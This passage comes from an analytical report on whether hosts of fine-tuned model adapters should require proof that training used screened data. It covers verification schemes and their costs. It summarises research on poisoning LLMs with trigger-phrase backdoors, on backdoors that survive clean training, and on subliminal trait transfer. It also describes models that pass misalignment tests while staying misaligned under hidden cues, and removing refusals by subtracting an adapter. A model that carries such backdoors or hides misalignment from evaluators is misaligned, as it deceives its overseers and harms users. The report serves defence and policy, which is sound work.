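The dependence on LoRA is a problem for hosts because most uploaded adapters are LoRA adapters. Later work also found the effect in data other than numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like That* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight new kinds of task, even after GPT-4.1 had filtered out references to the trait.

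Researchers chose animal preferences, such as a fondness for dolphins, because they are easy to measure. These preferences are harmless, but Schreiber and Goldstein cite Cloud and colleagues for the finding that misalignment can spread in the same way, which would matter more. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) sums up the follow-up work as showing that the effect is brittle. I would treat it as a minor risk of accidental harm, but content filters are badly suited to detecting it.

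*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where synthetic data came from and testing the model that generated it. A provenance proof for the adapter starts with the finished dataset, so it doesn't establish who or what wrote the examples. The host could ask the customer to name the generating model, but would again be relying on the customer's word unless the customer also generated the data inside a TEE.

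### The number of poisoned examples

Poisoning experiments, in which researchers plant backdoors through the training data, suggest that if a few harmful examples slip past the filter, the other 49,990 do little to dilute their effect.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They gave larger models proportionally more clean text and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack didn't work with 100 documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

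They then tested fine-tuning, which is closer to a host's problem. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. How often the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, and barely changed when the number of harmless examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the models continued to refuse harmful requests.

A host should therefore judge its filter by the total number of harmful examples it misses. If 200 of 50,000 examples are harmful and the filter catches 95% of them, ten remain. In a dataset of 500,000 with the same share of harmful examples, 100 would remain, and the extra harmless data would do little to offset them. An honest customer's data contains no trigger, though, and ordinary harmful examples may not follow exactly the same rule.

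Souly and colleagues studied simple backdoors and found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of them. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that developers normally do afterwards.

### Faults in the base model

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on text that was up to 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoors survived, and they worked more often in larger models. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally and did as well on capability tests as unpoisoned ones.

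The 0.1% share is far larger than Souly and colleagues needed, and the models are small. The result still matters for provenance, because a customer could unknowingly take a poisoned base model, train it on 50,000 harmless examples and produce a valid proof. The proof would confirm that training started from that base model, but the backdoor would remain.

A base model can also be unsafe simply because it lacks safety training. Developers of open-weight models often publish such a version alongside the assistant version. If a customer fine-tunes it on harmless examples that include no refusals, there is little reason to expect the result to refuse anything. A host can avoid this by accepting only base models it has approved.

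The host should be just as careful when a customer names a fine-tuned model as the starting point. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests for misalignment, but they still gave misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues from the code. Training on a screened dataset may therefore hide a fault in the starting model without removing it.

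### Faults in the training settings

A proof that model weights came from a screened dataset can be valid even if the training procedure was harmful. For example, training on refusals with every update reversed could make the model less likely to refuse. Screening the data therefore does not replace checking the loss function and the training settings.

Training settings within the normal range also affect a model's safety, but they don't change the result of screening its dataset. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made Llama-2-7b-Chat less safe after training on Alpaca. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint every few steps while training on insecure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 with no significant misalignment, but it was clearly misaligned by the end of the run, at about step 40. For GPT-4o,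 cutting the learning rate to 3% of its original value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task.

The host can also use this dependence on the training method to keep models safer. In *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), researchers fine-tuned five models on 300 openly harmful examples for 20 epochs. With ordinary training, all five went from almost never complying with harmful requests to complying with more than 96% of them. Adding a safety constraint to the training objective and adjusting its strength during the run kept compliance close to its starting level. *RefusalGuard* changes the training method differently and kept models much safer on the math problems, with competitive math results.

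A host could build such a method into its approved training program and require a proof that the customer used it. It could also require some refusal examples in the dataset. Guo and colleagues restored full refusal with 10 safety examples after training on 100 harmless ones, and with 50 after training on 5,000. Qi and colleagues had less success. Mixing 250 to 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of the worst replies from 31.8% to about 20%, still above the original 5.5%. Neither experiment tested for misalignment that appears only with particular cues, so refusal examples are a useful precaution but don't guarantee safe behavior.

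### What a record of the data is good for

It is still useful to know what a customer trained on. Openly harmful data do much more damage than ordinary data. In Qi and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples received the worst harmfulness score on 91.8% of requests, about three times as often as when it was fine-tuned on Alpaca. Harmful data can also teach a model dangerous things that it didn't know. Fine-tuning on math problems may make a model more willing to share what it knows, but it won't teach it a weapon recipe. If the host's filter is good and the proof is sound, a customer can no longer use the easiest and most effective method of making a model harmful.

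A proven dataset is also evidence about the customer. If the host later discovers that the data were deceptive, it can show that the customer submitted them and that the adapter was trained on them, so the customer can't blame a different file. Without a proof, the customer could claim that the harmful behavior came from the downloaded base model or an accident in training, and the host would have little evidence to refute this.

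A host that keeps its customers' datasets can screen them again when filters improve and pick out the adapters that need another look. Several groups are working on filters for the failures described above. *DataShield* looks for examples that seem harmless but would reduce safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) proposes a risk score for each example, because such examples can evade toxicity filters. The method in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* found and blocked subliminal traits without harming performance on the main task.

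To do this, the host has to store the examples, not just their hash. Qi and colleagues pointed out that inspecting customers' data even once raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and keeping the data for years would make those concerns worse. The customer could instead store the data and hand them over on request, and the host could use the hash to check that they hadn't changed.

Records also help after an incident. Training data attribution methods estimate how much particular examples influenced a model's behavior. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) applied them to emergent misalignment. Training on one selection of 5% of the harmful data gave misalignment rates of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size gave 20%. If a hosted adapter starts to misbehave, the host could use these methods to look for the examples responsible, then search other customers'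 datasets for them. If someone finds a backdoor in a popular base model, the host's records would show at once which adapters depend on that model.

These benefits require the first premise to be true, but not the third, because a record of the wrong dataset would misdirect an investigation. They are a better reason to ask for a proof than the hope that screened data will produce a safe model.

### Safe weights without a proof

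Conversely, weights without a proof may be safe. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the Llama adapter trained on 100 harmless examples complied with 2.4% of harmful requests, fewer than the original model did, while the one trained on 5,000 harmless examples complied with 44.8%. Suppose one customer trained the first adapter but lost the records, and another has complete records for the second. A host that decided on provenance alone would reject the first adapter and accept the second.

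A dataset that fails screening also doesn't prove that the model is harmful. Ayala's organization needed violent examples to train a classifier, which only sorts text into categories and does not write violent text. Other honest customers may have downloaded a good adapter whose trainer kept no records, or used a training program that the host hasn't reviewed. A host that refuses their weights loses their business and deprives them of a useful model, and may not prevent any harm.

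## What a requirement would cost, and whom it would stop

Training the adapter in the running example should take about 4.5 hours on one GPU, based on a similar job that Chantasantitam and colleagues timed. Any proof of where the adapter came from adds more work for the customer, the host or both.

### The same adapter under each scheme

Under every scheme, the customer gives the host the 50,000 declared examples for screening, so the table lists only what else the host receives. Figures marked "est." are estimates based on measurements from other models, batch sizes or hardware. The last column refers to the five links of the provenance claim: file, start, procedure, exclusivity and screening.

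| Scheme | Customer's extra time | Host's work per upload | Disclosed besides the data | What the host has to trust | Links established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | Seconds (est.) | Seconds (est.) | Hashes | The customer | None |
| Replay of 5 of 25 segments | Minutes, to save checkpoints (est.) | 0.9 GPU-hours (est.) | Settings, data order, checkpoints | Its tolerance and its choice of segments | Start and screening; the rest only in part |
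| Training Witnesses, replaying 17% of steps | At least 45 minutes (est.) | Reading the log | A record of every step | Software on the customer's machine | All five if the software holds, with a 17% to 99% chance of catching the 25 extra steps |
| Zero-knowledge proof, VeriLoRA | 71 to 144 days on one GPU (est.) | 31 hours of checking (est.) | Program and settings | Cryptography and the checking program | All five |
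| Zero-knowledge proof, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | 1.2 to 18 days (est., from unconfirmed figures) | Under a second, plus a commitment to the data | Program and settings | Cryptography and the checking program | All five |
| Attested hardware in a rented data center | About 14 minutes (est.) | Seconds (est.) | Settings | Chipmakers and the cloud company | All five |
| Retraining by the host | None | 4.5 GPU-hours (est.) | Settings | Its own machines | All five |

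If a data-center GPU rents for $3 an hour, retraining the adapter costs about $14. Attested training adds less than $1 to the customer's bill, unless the cloud company charges more for confidential machines. A VeriLoRA proof costs $5,100 to $10,400. Xia and colleagues list two to four GPUs as the hardware for *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, which puts the proof at roughly $175 to $5,200.

The compute needed for both proving and retraining grows with the number of examples, so a proof that takes several hundred times as much compute as retraining for a small job does so for a large one too.

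### If the host trains the adapter itself

The host wouldn't need a proof if it screened the declared dataset, trained an adapter on it with its own program, and served that adapter. The customer's 25 undeclared steps would then have no effect, because the host would never run the weights they changed. The host also wouldn't need a tolerance for rounding, since it would have no reason to compare the two adapters.

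At this size, replaying a sample of five of the 25 segments instead of retraining the whole adapter saves only 3.6 GPU-hours, or about $11. If a customer put all the extra steps in one segment, the sample would have an 80% chance of missing it. A host with 1,000 such uploads a month would need about six GPUs to retrain every adapter, or one or two to replay the samples.

Customers may object that, because of rounding, the host's retrained adapter differs from the one they tested. A company that has already approved its own adapter for answering insurance questions, for example, would have to test the host's version again. Retraining also turns an upload into a hosted fine-tuning job, which some customers were trying to avoid. Neither retraining nor a proof helps an organization like Ayala's, whose data fails the screening.

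### Jobs that retraining does not cover

Some customers can't show the host their data, for example because it contains medical records. An ordinary proof doesn't help them, since the host still has to read the data to screen it. But the hardware system built by Chantasantitam and colleagues can also attest to the result of a calculation on a dataset, such as the distribution of some attribute, without revealing the records. With the dataset in memory, attesting to such a calculation added about four seconds to a 339-minute job. A host could supply its filter as the program and accept an attestation that the filter flagged nothing.

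A customer who has the filter can privately try variations of a harmful dataset until one passes. The host can prevent this by running the filter and the training in a TEE on its own servers. The attestation would then assure the customer that the host can't read the data. Keeping the data secret is therefore a reason to use trusted hardware, but not necessarily a reason to have the customer make the proof.

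Custom training methods are a better reason to use attested hardware. The host's own program may not support a new loss function, while attested hardware can run any code, though somebody still has to review that code. Liu and Sharma present the privacy of the training method as an advantage of their log, but a host that can't see the method can't confirm the procedure link. The cost of a review depends on the program, not the number of adapters, so a company can spread it over 200 adapters trained with the same program.

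Repeating a run to check it is also a poor choice when the run is very long. If a customer spends 10,000 GPU-hours retraining all the weights of a large model, repeating the run would cost another $30,000 at the assumed price. Confidential mode would add 1,000 to 1,300 GPU-hours at the slowdown Asad and Grunseid measured, and a zero-knowledge proof would take millions of GPU-hours. Trusted hardware is the obvious candidate, although PAL\*M doesn't yet cover training across several machines.

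There are fewer options for fine-tuning that is already finished. A customer can't add trusted hardware or Training Witnesses to a run after it ends, and replay requires checkpoints that many people delete. The host can retrain the model if the customer still has the data. If another host did the fine-tuning, a manifest signed by that host is enough, provided the new host trusts its screening.

### Which customers could comply

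A company with its own training pipeline is in the best position to comply, because it knows what data it used and can rent a confidential GPU for its next run. Its main difficulty is that it may have to switch to an approved training program or wait for the host to review the one it already uses.

A hobbyist who downloaded an adapter usually has much less evidence of how it was trained. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examined the files and descriptions of 63,288 image-generation adapters on a large public site. About 21% came with a detailed training record, including the optimizer, the learning rate and information about the images. Another 45% listed only the base model, the number of steps and one trigger word. Even the detailed records don't prove what an adapter was trained on, because an uploader can edit them. These figures may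 not hold for text adapters.

The same survey found that the amount of detail depended mostly on the training software. Two programs account for about two-thirds of the adapters. If both recorded a hash of the dataset by default, many more hobbyists would have at least something to declare, without learning anything about provenance.

Honest people also get basic facts wrong. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, checked whether each of 80 public adapters matched its base model and noticeably changed the weights. Only six passed. The result sounds worse than it is, because an adapter that fails the match may work well on another base model. But one adapter listed for Llama 3.1 had been trained on Llama 3, and another changed the weights too little to have any practical effect. A host that enforced exact declarations would reject many customers for mistakes like these.

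The holder of a merged model needs a proof for every part. If one adapter in four had a proof and people combined adapters at random, only one in 256 merges of four adapters would have all four proofs.

Complete proofs would not be enough, because a merge can also subtract an adapter. If a customer trains an adapter on 50,000 polite refusals, truthfully proves what the training data was, and then subtracts the adapter from the base model, the result may refuse less. The host can't just ban subtraction, because it has ordinary uses. When Aharon and colleagues searched for the best way to combine four adapters, the setting that scored highest on their small set of school math problems subtracted half of the math adapter. A host that accepts merges therefore has to check how much of each adapter is added or subtracted, as well as the proofs.

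The owner of an older model may have no training data or settings and no way to reach the person who trained it. No proof scheme can help that customer, so the host can only examine the weights and the model's behavior.

### Which customers the rule would stop

In an invented example, 1,000 customers want to upload adapters. Ten of them intend harm, and one in five of the others can produce a proof. A host that requires proof would turn away 792 honest customers along with the ten dishonest ones, so the value of the requirement depends heavily on what those ten do next.

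An uploader without a proof could still run the model at home if it is small enough. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 GB at half precision, which fits on a good gaming GPU. The uploader could also run it on a rented server or upload it to another host, since none of the six described earlier asks for a proof. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews several arguments of this kind. One is that a few cloud companies can't control access to open-weight models, because people can run them in so many other places. Another is that restricting access to such models without also governing the hardware only moves the risk elsewhere.

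The rule would matter more for large models. A model with 400 billion weights takes up about 800 GB at half precision, so the weights alone fill ten 80 GB GPUs. Running it privately is expensive, so a refusal from several major hosts would be a real obstacle. The rule would also hinder someone who needs to serve thousands of people at once, such as the operator of a fraud scheme, more than someone who wants a harmful model for private use.

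The rule could prevent harm to companies that unknowingly download an adapter with a backdoor, even if determined attackers go elsewhere. These companies aren't trying to evade the rule, so if the host refuses the adapter for lack of proof, they might train their own or look for one with a record.

Identity checks would make a proof more useful. Ansari describes a proposal for the US government to require compute providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks do to prevent money laundering. A host that did this could stop a rejected customer from trying again with a new account, and it would know whom to hold responsible for a deceptive dataset. Customers upload weights much less often than they send prompts, so checking identity at upload should be manageable.

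### Required, tiered or optional

Requiring proof for every upload is easy to explain and leaves dishonest customers no way to upload weights without it. It also turns away more of the honest customers than any other design, and it applies to small models that anyone can run at home.

A host could require proof only for capable models or risky uses, but the size of the fine-tuning run would be no use as a trigger. Ansari compares legal regimes that set thresholds on training compute. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$ operations, and a US reporting rule, since revoked, applied above $10^{26}$. Training the adapter in the running example takes about $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, assuming 2,048 tokens per example. The EU threshold is more than two million times higher.

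The base model is a better basis for deciding which uploads need proof, since a host that applies an adapter to its own copy knows which model it is. Large base models are also harder to run privately, and Schreiber and Goldstein found them more prone to misalignment after narrow fine-tuning. Many business customers could still afford retraining. If compute grows in proportion to the number of weights, retraining the example adapter on a 400-billion-weight model would take about 225 GPU-hours and cost about $675.

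A trigger based on use is harder to apply because the customer states the intended use, and a dishonest customer can name a harmless one. This kind of trigger makes more sense where the host or a regulator can see the use directly, for example in a hospital's system.

The third design makes proof optional and rewards it with lighter checks, which lets the host concentrate on customers without proof. Dishonest customers would choose the route without proof, so that route has to be safe enough by itself. The host should still run the ordinary behavior tests for everyone, since harmless data often weakens refusals. For customers with proof, it could reasonably reduce the search for hidden triggers, because a sound proof that the weights came from screened data rules out the easiest way to plant one.

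Some researchers want to inspect the weights directly when an upload comes without proof. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) covers the case where a host must judge, from only the adapter and the base model, whether the adapter was trained on child sexual abuse material. The host can't test for this by generating images.

Africa and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, studied the same problem with a harmless substitute. They trained image adapters on faces of children, youths or adults, then extracted the main direction in which each adapter changed the model's output. A simple classifier used these directions to tell the three groups apart, scoring 0.993 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It didn't have to run the model or generate any images.

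That check takes much less computation than a proof and works on downloaded adapters, but it may not work on the running example. Each test adapter had learned one subject, and the method relies on the strongest change. In an adapter trained on 200 harmful examples among 50,000, the strongest change comes from the other examples, so the check could easily miss the harmful part. The host also has to know which category it is looking for.

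### Who wants training verification, and who doubts it

Many proposals for verifying AI training concern agreements between countries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes more than 20 mechanisms, arranged in six layers, for checking that large-scale development and deployment follow the rules. It argues that tests of public products don't reveal private uses, and that people may want to know a model's training history as well as its behavior.

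*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that a developer give its training transcript to a data center that both sides trust, which would rerun parts of the training. It also considers chips that occasionally save a signed snapshot, or a hash, of the weights in their memory. It rates the feasibility of these chips as medium, with a time horizon of one to five years.

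These proposals only partly apply to uploaded adapters. Inspectors can count the thousands of chips a government needs for a huge secret training run, but the customer in the running example needs one GPU for an afternoon. Unlike a treaty inspector, though, a host can refuse to run the model, or can train its own version.

The tools' developers are more optimistic about using them now. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* calls its method "feasible today" for real fine-tuning jobs and recommends combining proofs of the arithmetic with trusted hardware that controls access to the data. Liu and Sharma call Training Witnesses "immediately applicable at academic and open-weight scales" and have launched a public leaderboard where researchers can submit certified runs. A host also has to plan for customers who, unlike these researchers, have no reason to cooperate.

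Reuel and colleagues are more cautious. They list proof-of-learning and the verification of training data among the open problems of AI governance, and make "no claims about the feasibility" of solving them. They also warn against relying on technical fixes for problems that are partly political. Ansari questions the emphasis on training, because a model's abilities increasingly depend on how people run it. He notes that fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in safeguards, while platform controls can survive. This is a reason for hosts to monitor what models do after the hosts accept them, with or without a proof.

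Current practice is far from requiring such proof. Model-sharing sites still rely heavily on what uploaders say, according to *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026). Their moderators work from descriptions, tags, trigger words and sample images.
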